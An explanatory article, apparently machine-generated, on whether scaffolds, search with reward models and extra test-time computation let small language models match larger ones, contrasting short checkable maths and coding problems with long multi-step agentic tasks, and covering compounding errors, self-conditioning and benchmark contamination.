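# Does scaffolding help small AI models on long agentic tasks, or mainly on short checkable problems?

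## What the dispute is about and how gains are measured

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using numbers called parameters that it learned in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and run in data centres. Small models, here those with up to about 40 billion parameters, can run on a single graphics card, and developers have released many of them for anyone to download. A small model that answers once is usually weaker than a large one of the same generation. Engineers can narrow the difference without retraining by letting the small model compute for longer and by adding software that gives it tools and checks its work. With search and a checker, a one-billion-parameter model has outscored a 405-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Researchers disagree about whether similar gains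 occur on tasks that take hundreds of steps, and the answer matters for judging how much danger the open release of small models adds.

### Scaffolds, checkers and extra computation

A sudoku can take half an hour to solve but a minute to check, because checking only means confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* lists sudoku as a prime example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. A program that tries complete grids and keeps one that passes the check needs to be right only once.

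Arranging a week's holiday for six people means reading emails about dates, comparing flights, keeping to a budget, booking rooms and noticing when one booking rules out another. A wrong date early on spoils every later booking, some bookings can't be refunded, and there is no quick way to check whether the plan is good. This is an agentic task, meaning the model acts repeatedly through tools, such as a search page or a calendar, and sees the result of each action. It is also a long-horizon task, meaning one that needs many dependent steps or would take a skilled person a long time.

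A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and checks without changing its parameters. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, conclude that the scaffold is often what limits an agent, because the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better one. *KLong* (2026), a paper on training agents for very long tasks, by contrast describes add-ons such as sub-agents and context management as system-level fixes that do not improve the agent's inherent ability. Both may be right, but the whole system matters when asking what someone could do with a downloaded model, since that person can download a scaffold too.

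Test-time compute is the computation a model uses when it is run. It is sequential when the model reasons or interacts for longer, and parallel when the model makes several attempts and one is selected. Agents combine the two. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) describes how an agent revises, backtracks, calls on sub-agents and decides when to stop. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested both forms on agents built from leading models, including open models that all had at least 80 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with longer interaction up to a point, then levelled off or fell. Repeated attempts produced more correct answers, but the agents often failed to identify them. Large models can therefore also struggle to turn extra computation into completed long tasks.

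Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a pass@10 of 40% and a pass@100 of 99%. Using those successes requires a verifier to identify them. A verifier is anything that scores or checks an attempt, such as unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the correct output), a proof checker or a second model trained to grade.

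*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that imperfect verifiers limit how much a model can gain by retrying until an answer passes. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, and its tests accept every right answer and one wrong answer in twenty. In 1,000 attempts, 50 right answers pass and so do about 48 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right only about 51% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. The paper concluded from two sets of short coding exercises that no number of retries would let a weak model match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

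### Three claims in the sceptical view

The sceptical view contains three claims, and a reader can accept one without the next:

1. Gains from scaffolds and test-time compute concentrate on short problems with a cheap and reliable check, such as competition mathematics and programming puzzles.
2. Long tasks defeat small models, because errors build up, plans fail and the models misuse their tools.
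3. Amplification therefore adds little to the hazard of openly released small models, because serious harm takes long, multi-step work.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest recent evidence on where gains appear. It reports results for five low-cost models given extra computation on 350 tasks. In mathematics, having a model write three answers and choose among them raised the average score by 4.0 percentage points. In programming, having it write two programs and keeping the one that passed more of the published examples raised the average by 6.2 points. No method raised the average on workflows in simulated everyday apps or on command-line tasks.

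That pattern fits the first claim but cannot establish it. The researchers warn that task type, difficulty, feedback and the form of the method all changed together between domains. Many of the workflow runs also failed before the agent acted, so they are weak evidence about whether comparing plans helps. One model, MiniMax M2.5, failed at a preparatory stage in as many as 159 of 160 workflows. All five models also each have more than 40 billion total parameters.

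The claim about long tasks starts from step accuracy, the chance that a model performs a single step correctly. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task succeeds about 37% of the time if mistakes can't be repaired. A scaffold that catches mistakes as they happen keeps them from compounding this way. Self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes once its own earlier mistakes are in its context, makes success less likely than this calculation suggests. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that small agents do fall behind as tasks lengthen, though which of these mechanisms is responsible is a separate question.

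The claim about hazard also depends on harmful projects being long in the relevant sense, and on no person helping the model through the parts it cannot do. The claim matters because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. According to the November 2025 update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. The best open models are large, so small ones presumably trail by more.

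### The case for small agents

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a position paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, that most calls an agent makes to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a field, filling in a template, or writing a command in the one format that the surrounding code accepts. In their view, these calls need far less ability than a general-purpose model has, and a small model can do one such job reliably after being fine-tuned (trained further) on examples from the agent's own logs. They put the cost of running a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of running one with 70 to 175 billion.

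Belcak and colleagues respond to the objection that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, however narrow the job. They argue that fine-tuning can make a small model as reliable as a given job requires, that extra test-time compute costs less on a small model, and that agent designers already break complex problems into simple pieces. They recommend that agents use small models by default and large ones sparingly, and NVIDIA's web page for the paper likewise advises reserving large models for more complex reasoning.

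The paper estimates what share of the calls to a large model a specialised small one could take over in three open-source agents. The estimates are 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% for Cradle, which operates ordinary programs through screenshots. These are judgements about how each system works, and the paper reports no trial in which small models took over the calls. The calls left to large models involve adaptive planning, debugging, keeping track of context and recovering from unexpected errors, which is close to sceptics' list of weaknesses.

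The share of calls a small model can handle also differs from the share of tasks it can complete. If a task needs ten calls and the model has a 60% chance of handling each, independently of the others, it will handle all ten in about 0.6% of tasks. Real calls are not independent, so the true figure would be higher, though still below 60%. Belcak and colleagues could therefore be right about most calls even if a small model working alone fails most long tasks. Similarly, *AgenticQwen* (2026), which presents a family of small models trained for tool use, argues that such models can support complex real-world workflows but concedes that deep search, where an agent gathers material from many sources, needs more context than its 8- and 30-billion-parameter models can take in.

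### Length, difficulty and checkability

People arguing about "hard, long tasks" often conflate three properties that can vary separately. Length is the number of dependent steps a task requires. Chen and colleagues treat it as a property of the task, and distinguish it from the amount of text a model can read at once and from whether a system retains information between sessions. Difficulty is how likely a competent solver is to fail at the steps or miss the idea the solution needs. Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

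| Length | Difficulty | Checkability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Easy | Easy | Rewriting a date in a required format |
| Short | Hard | Easy | A competition mathematics problem with a known numerical answer |
| Short | Hard | Hard | Predicting whether a new drug will pass its trials |
| Long | Easy | Easy | Entering 5,000 receipts in a ledger whose totals must match the bank's |
| Long | Easy | Hard | Transcribing a hundred hours of interviews |
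| Long | Hard | Easy | Repairing a fault in a large program that has thorough tests |
| Long | Hard | Hard | Working out a company's strategy for a new market |

Tasks can be "hard to check" for different reasons, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against treating them as a single natural kind. Checking the interviews in the table takes a lot of work, but anyone can do it by listening again. The drug prediction can't be checked for years, no matter how much money or effort is available.

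It also matters whether the agent can check its work before it finishes. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may grade every result perfectly with tests that the agent never sees. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, researchers could automatically grade both the programming tasks and the tasks in simulated apps, but only the programming tasks gave the model a usable verifier while it worked. Programs could run on published examples before submission, whereas an agent in the simulated apps saw only the apps' responses, and its actions persisted.

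Many studies rank tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, which further blurs the distinction between length and difficulty. A model's time horizon is the task length, on that scale, at which it succeeds at a stated rate, often 50%. Alazraki and colleagues adopt human solution time because it combines reasoning, planning and execution in one number. But an hour-long task may consist of one hard proof or sixty simple steps, so a model that fails at it could be failing because of its difficulty or its length.

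### Lift and gap

Lift is how much a model improves over its unaided score. The gap is the remaining difference between a small model's score and a larger one's, and it means little without knowing which scaffold each model has. A rise from 5% to 10% doubles a model's score but leaves 90% of the tasks unsolved.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, tested a scaffold on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated apps. The scaffold raised the share of tasks completed by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 5.4% to 8.9%. A compressed version of the model went from 3.0% to 5.9%. They describe both results as roughly doubling performance, though the first is an increase by a factor of 1.65, or 3.5 percentage points. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o completed 48.8% of tasks in the benchmark's original evaluation, so the scaffold narrowed Qwen3-8B's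 gap to that score from about 43 points to about 40.

Which model gained more can depend on whether gains are measured as ratios or in percentage points. Suppose a scaffold takes a small model from 10% to 20% and a large one from 40% to 70%. The small model's score has doubled while the large one's has grown by a factor of only 1.75, but the gap between them has widened from 30 points to 50. A ratio is undefined when the starting score is zero, as it was for one model tested by Yang and colleagues, which went from completing none of 160 app workflows to completing three.

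The gain from scaffolding depends on both the model and the scaffold, and small details of the scaffold can turn a gain into a loss or a loss into a gain. When Yang and colleagues had each model write three programs and then judge which to submit, the average programming score was 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. The judging step often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases, which required no new computation, turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Using the published examples instead of the judge to choose a program raised the gain to 6.8 points.

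Comparisons are also misleading when the number of attempts differs. McClendon and colleagues note that another team reported 32.85% for the unaided Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. They attribute the gap from their own 5.4% to that way of counting, but it can't explain all of it, because the other team's average over single attempts was 14.97%, still nearly three times as high. Differences in how the model sampled its answers, or the 12,000-token limit that McClendon and colleagues set on its context, may account for some of the rest.

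### What counts as small

A model's size can mean its total parameters or its active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. The two counts differ in a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, one of the five models in the study by Yang and colleagues, has 80 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. The active count largely determines the computation per token, while the total determines how much memory the machine needs. At two bytes per parameter, this model needs 160 gigabytes. A limit of 40 billion total parameters reflects what an individual can run. Compressed to half a byte each, 40 billion parameters take 20 gigabytes, which just fits on a 24-gigabyte card like the one McClendon and colleagues used.

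Belcak and colleagues instead call a model small if it runs at a useful speed on a common consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models under 10 billion parameters, and they expect the limit to change with the hardware. The largest agent that Alazraki and colleagues tested has 32 billion, so both ends of their comparison are small by the definition used here. Performance at a given size can also change. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), by the developers of Agents-A1, claims that training on long tasks lets this mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters match or beat models with a trillion parameters at long-horizon work in science and research. If independent tests confirm this, some of what sceptics attribute to size is due to training.

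## Mathematics problems: small models with search and a checker

A 1-billion-parameter model outscored a 405-billion-parameter one on competition mathematics. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters extra computation on two sets of problems. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) contains 30 harder ones whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers used the known answers for grading but did not give them to the models, so choosing among a model's attempts required another method.

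### From many attempts to one answer

If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right, called pass@64 or coverage at 64 attempts, is about 96%. About three of the 64 answers will be right, and the system has to pick out one of them.

The simplest way to choose is a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer. It needs no checker, and it works when wrong attempts give different answers. If 61 of 64 attempts are wrong but no two of them agree, the three matching right answers win. But a tempting misreading of the problem can lead many attempts to the same wrong answer. If 20% of attempts give one wrong answer and 5% give the right one, the wrong answer wins by about 13 votes to 3, and more attempts make that result more certain. Systems that vote on every step of a long task also need the wrong attempts at each step to differ.

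Best-of-N sampling replaces the vote with a score. The model writes N complete solutions, a verifier scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the final answer. A common variant adds the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If one solution reaches 12 with a score of 0.9, and two others reach 15 with scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the basic method gives 12, while the variant gives 15, whose scores total 1.1.

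The verifier in these experiments is a process reward model, a second language model that scores each step of a solution. Training one requires a label for every step. Human graders can supply the labels, but Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated them automatically in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They had a model finish the solution many times from each intermediate step, and used the results to estimate how likely that step was to lead to the right answer.

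Step scores make it possible to search while the model is still writing. Beam search with a budget of 16 and a width of 4 works like this:

1. The model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four possible next steps for each of those, which makes 16 partial solutions again.
4. The search repeats the scoring, pruning and extending until the solutions are complete, then chooses among them as in best-of-N.

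Beam search can therefore directly reduce compounding errors by removing a bad step before the model builds on it. This works because abandoning half a solution wastes only computation. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't go back so easily.

### The scores and their cost

Liu and colleagues tested best-of-N, beam search and a variant that splits the search into independent branches, mostly with budgets between 4 and 256. For each small model, they report the best strategy, which they call compute-optimal. The larger models in the comparison answered each problem once.

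| Model | Method | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Compute-optimal | 66.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Compute-optimal, budget of 512 | 72.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Compute-optimal | 75.6 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | One answer | 71.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Compute-optimal | 76.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | One answer | 74.6 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Compute-optimal | 95.2 | 83.3 |
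| o1 | One answer | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | One answer | 97.3 | 79.8 |

The 1B model needed a budget of 512 to beat the 405B model on MATH-500, where it won by less than a point, and it lost on AIME. The 3B model beat the 405B model on both, though on AIME it solved only nine problems to the larger model's seven. According to the paper's abstract, the 7B model beat DeepSeek-R1 on both sets, but the table shows a win only on AIME.

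In these comparisons, only the small model gets help. Liu and colleagues also gave the same help to the whole Qwen2.5 family on MATH-500, and the small models gained more than the large ones. The 0.5B model rose from 31.6% to 76.4%, the 7B model from 76.8% to 91.0%, and the 72B model from 83.8% to 91.8%. The gap between the 7B and 72B models shrank from 7.0 points to 0.8, and the gap between the 0.5B and 72B models shrank from 52 points to 15. Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect, since every model from 7B upwards scored between 90% and 92% with help.

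The researchers count 3.07 × 10^17 arithmetic operations for the 3B model to produce its answers and 4.25 × 10^17 for the 405B model. They do not mention the reward model in this count. At the usual two operations per parameter per token, a 7B reward model reading everything the 3B model wrote would add about 7 × 10^17 operations, bringing the small system to more than twice the computation of the 405B model. The small system would still run on much cheaper hardware, because at two bytes per parameter the 3B and 7B models together take about 20 gigabytes of memory, while the 405B model takes 810.

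### How much depends on the reward model

The 7B model scored 91.0% with a 72B reward model, about ten times its size. With a 7B reward model it scored 88.0%, so a system made entirely of small models kept most of the gain. On AIME, it solved one more problem with the larger reward model than with the smaller one (36.7% against 33.3%).

Reward models often work poorly on solutions from a different model than the one they were trained to score. When Liu and colleagues paired Llama-3.1-8B with some of the older reward models, search did worse on MATH-500 than a plain majority vote. On AIME, larger compute budgets greatly raised the chance that at least one attempt reached the right answer, but the system chose the right answer on only moderately more problems.

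In one of the paper's examples, a wrong solution received a score of 0.99. The problem gives a right triangle DEF with its right angle at E, where EF is 7 and the sine of angle D is 0.7, and asks for the length of DE. The hypotenuse DF is 10, so DE is √51, or about 7.1, but the solution mistook DE for the hypotenuse and answered 10. In another example, two correct solutions to the same problem ended with scores of 0.68 and 0.12. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to biases from training, including sensitivity to the length of a step.

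More search can make these errors worse because it selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Snell and colleagues found that beam search became less accurate on easy questions as its budget grew. Some of the solutions it selected ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

### Problems the model almost never solves

Snell and colleagues introduced compute-optimal allocation, which uses a problem's difficulty to decide how to use a fixed amount of computation on it. They tested it on 500 competition problems with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five difficulty groups by how often the model was right. Repeatedly revising an answer worked best on easy problems. Harder ones did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts or, in separate experiments,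 with beam search. Choosing the method by difficulty roughly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the attempts, not counting the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty.

They selected the best method for each group on half the questions and scored it on the other half, then swapped the halves. Liu and colleagues don't describe a similar precaution, so their compute-optimal scores may be somewhat too high.

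Snell and colleagues then compared two uses of the same total computation: training a model with about 14 times as many parameters, or giving the smaller model more computation per answer. A model M times larger takes M times as much computation to train and to run. If R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens, the smaller model can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times its normal computation on each answer for the same total. When M is 14, that is about 258 times if R is 0.16 and about 16 times if R is 22.

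On easy questions, the smaller model generally beat the larger one. On harder questions, its advantage disappeared as R rose, because it had less extra computation for each answer. Someone who downloads a finished model uses no computation to train it, so the comparison with a high R is closer to their situation.

No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions, because correct answers to them are so rare. By the coverage formula, a model that answers a question correctly once in 2,048 attempts has only about a 12% chance of producing a right answer in 256 attempts. Average scores can hide this limit. Of two models that both average 5%, one that succeeds on 5% of attempts at every problem can reach 96% coverage with 64 attempts, while one that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others stays at 5%. Snell and colleagues' result is therefore evidence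 that difficulty limits these methods even when all the questions are short.

### Programs and hidden tests

In competitive programming, tests can act as the checker. A contest problem usually comes with a few published examples, and the contest's judge runs each submission on hidden tests, which often include larger inputs and strict time limits. A scaffold can discard every program that fails an example, but some of the programs that pass them all will be wrong or too slow, and it can't use the examples to tell which. A contestant with one submission has to guess among them. If the contest allows unlimited submissions, the scaffold can use the hidden tests as the checker.

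Writing more tests is hard because each test needs a correct output, and producing one may require a correct solution. The system in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) therefore trains a model to grade its own programs. In preliminary experiments, adding unit tests improved the results further. *V1* (2026) describes a related approach that trains models to compare their own solutions in pairs. The same problem of selecting a solution arises with repeated attempts to repair software repositories, where each attempt is much longer.

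### Newer reasoning models

Many recent models are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, which changes what outside search can add. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared ways of using extra attempts on AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It tested eight open models, four with 32 billion parameters and the rest larger. Majority voting over eight attempts was the most reliable method. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B scored 90.0% with majority voting and 83.3% with beam search. R1-32B, which is smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and was trained on its solutions, scored 80.0% with voting and 60.0% with beam search.

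Widening the beam left accuracy flat or reduced it. But this beam search used no reward model and kept the partial solutions with the highest probability under the model. The result is therefore evidence against searching without a separate checker, and it doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues also found that no single method was best for every model. With a method that favoured the attempts that finished first, R1-32B scored 83.3% on AIME 2024, but Qwen3-32B scored only 40.0%.

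A more elaborate scaffold can still help on problems where majority voting mostly fails. In the scaffold described in *TMAS* (Jing, Yi and colleagues, 2026), copies of a model solve a problem in parallel, check one another's solutions and keep shared notes for later rounds. Twenty rounds produce 160 solutions and 1,280 checks for each problem. The test set was 50 olympiad problems that Qwen3-4B had solved at most once in eight tries. That model scored 6.0% with a majority vote over 64 attempts and 17.1% with the scaffold. Qwen3-30B, which also counts as small, went from 24.0% to 40.5%.

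Here the 30B model gained more than the 4B model, and the gap between them widened from 18.0 points to 23.4. The problems selected were ones the 4B model usually failed, which put it at a disadvantage from the start. Training the 4B model to work within the scaffold then raised its score to 30.9% and cut the gap to 9.6 points, though the 30B model had no such training.

Training can also make search less necessary. Liu and colleagues raised an ordinary 7B model's score on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 36.7% by adding search with a 72B reward model. A 7B model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.3% with a single answer per problem.

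*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) reports much higher scores for a 3B model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. The model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, and a test-time method that assesses the reliability of individual claims added only 2.8 points. On 400 olympiad-level problems, the model scored 76.4%, or 80.6% with that method, compared with 78.3% for the 671B-parameter DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the checking now happens during training, where known answers and program tests determine the reward.

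The training allowed up to 64,000 tokens for a problem and its solution, so small models can evidently learn to sustain long reasoning when the final answer is checkable. This does not show that they can complete agentic tasks. Xu and colleagues concede that their model trails larger ones on GPQA Diamond. They suggest that reasoning can be compressed into a few billion parameters, but that broad factual knowledge needs many more.

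### Whether the models had seen the problems

Benchmark problems and their solutions circulate online, so they can end up in training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On AIME 2024 the figures were 20% and 0%. On a newer set, LiveMathBench, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem.

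This casts most doubt on the Qwen results in the study by Liu and colleagues, including the 0.5B model's win over GPT-4o on MATH-500. The 7B model that beat DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 is also derived from Qwen. The small Llama models' wins over the 405B Llama are more reliable, since Wu and colleagues found little memorisation in the Llama model they tested. However, the strongest reward models used with the small Llama models were built on Qwen2.5-Math, and reward-model training had included problems from the same collection as MATH-500. The reward models may therefore have checked these solutions better than they would check solutions to unfamiliar problems.

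Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole gain from search, because a model that had memorised the answers should also do well with one attempt. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 10.2% on AIME 2024 before further training, which suggests that it could not reliably recall complete solutions. It scored 5.3% on AIME 2026, which was held after the model's release.

VibeThinker-3B came out four months after AIME 2026, so that contest is a weaker safeguard against memorisation for this model. Xu and colleagues say they removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the test sets, but such filters can miss paraphrases. Their test on programming contests from the website LeetCode is more convincing, because the contests ran from 25 April to 31 May 2026, shortly before the model's release in June. LeetCode's judge accepted 96.1% of the model's submissions.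 Memorisation is unlikely to explain that result, although the company ran the evaluation itself.

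## A running sum over many turns: how errors build up

An agent can fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan or makes mistakes while carrying out a good one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the third cause by giving models the complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to repeat easy arithmetic many times.

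The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the researchers name one word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The researchers choose the words, so the model has nothing to plan, and each run uses new numbers, so memorised answers don't help. The main comparison covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all small by the definition used here.

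### From step accuracy to task length

How long a task should a model manage if it rarely slips? Sinha and colleagues derive an answer from two assumptions. The model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and it never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step fails the whole task. The chance of getting H steps right in a row is then p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore:

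H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 7 | about 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | about 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 223 | about 10 |

When step accuracy p is close to 1, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising step accuracy from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 620, even though the gain in percentage points is slightly smaller.

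This arithmetic can support either side of the dispute. A small model that scores one point below a large one on a short test may complete only half as many steps on a long task. But a scaffold that removes half of the small model's errors would close that gap.

### Larger models last longer

All the models except the two with 4 billion parameters were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, a horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%, well below the models' first-turn accuracy. To check whether the models got worse as they went along, Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell over the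 run, so the formula's assumption of constant accuracy fails.

Within both families, larger models lasted for more turns, even though the task needs no knowledge beyond the prompt and most of the smaller models could already do a single step. Further tests showed that the difficulty was keeping track of the total while doing something else. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They slowly lost accuracy when they kept a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

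A few of the failures are weak evidence of poor arithmetic. Qwen3-8B often wrote a sum such as "39 + 51 = 90" where the rules allowed only the total, and the researchers counted this as an error. A scaffold could read just the last number, or hand the whole task to a short program that would keep the total accurately. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that tools can take over some execution, but argue that many steps in real work are too fuzzy to turn into a program, and that calling the right tools repeatedly also requires reliable execution.

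### Mistakes in the history

The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, a pattern called the self-conditioning effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which may be another wrong total when the text is a list of wrong totals.

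Greater size helped with length but not with earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but planted errors still made them worse. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also reports separate effects of length and earlier errors, in a similar experiment on long written answers.

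Evidence from realistic tasks is less precise. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game of household chores). They caution that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is subjective.

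### Thinking, shorter histories and votes

Qwen3 models can run in a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before each reply. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

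Written reasoning also let models do more within a turn. All of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models could reliably handle two words per turn with it, but none could without it. Size alone did little to make up for its absence. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, could not add more than six numbers in one turn without written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100.

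*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat the problem as solved. It found that putting failed attempts at reasoning problems into the context of 11 models lowered accuracy by 10–20%, and that new attempts repeated the structure of the old mistakes. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself eliminated the effect. However, a failed attempt at the same problem may be harder to ignore than an old running total.

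A scaffold can also shorten the history. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in Gemma 3 12B's context, the model stayed accurate for longer, and smaller windows worked better. This suits a running sum because the last total is all the model needs from earlier turns. But many tasks depend on details from much earlier, and a scaffold would have to select which ones to keep.

Self-checking prompts worked less well. The researchers told models to verify their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before continuing. Gemma 3 models improved in the early turns but then filled their context with checks and collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

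Taking a majority vote over several direct answers at each turn helped Gemma 3 12B only marginally. Step-by-step reasoning helped much more with about the same number of tokens per turn. Voting on each step works far better when every attempt starts from a short prompt containing only the current state, because the attempts then share no history of mistakes.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how much the choice of context matters for one small model. Serval ran a compressed Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a 400-step ledger. At each step the model had to number the record, add two integers, copy a code and recognise codes it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, but when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each step, the numbering failed in all 20 runs.

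Information meant to help could do the same damage. Listing the codes already seen reduced errors in recognising repeats, but it also broke the numbering in every run. In another test, Serval inserted a record number that was ten too high into the model's own history, and the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct number, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20. The correct number came from a program with access to the true state, which is easy to arrange for a counter but much harder for a judgement such as whether a bug is fixed.

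These experiments give some support to the case for small models, since written reasoning and a well-managed context let models keep doing easy work for much longer. But larger models again lasted for more turns when Sinha and colleagues gave models ten words per turn with reasoning turned on. There was also no single best way to divide the work. For the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did poorly when they were spread over many simple turns, while Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns. A scaffold may therefore need to be tuned to its model.

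### Ord's half-life

The compounding formula counts steps, which are hard to define in real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to time, using results from METR, a research organisation that times people on tasks, mostly in software, and then tests agents on them. Ord proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has a constant chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. This chance per unit of time is called the hazard rate.

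With a constant hazard rate, each agent has a half-life T, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Under this model, the length at 80% success is about a third of the length at 50%, and the length at 99% is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

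Ord read the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%.

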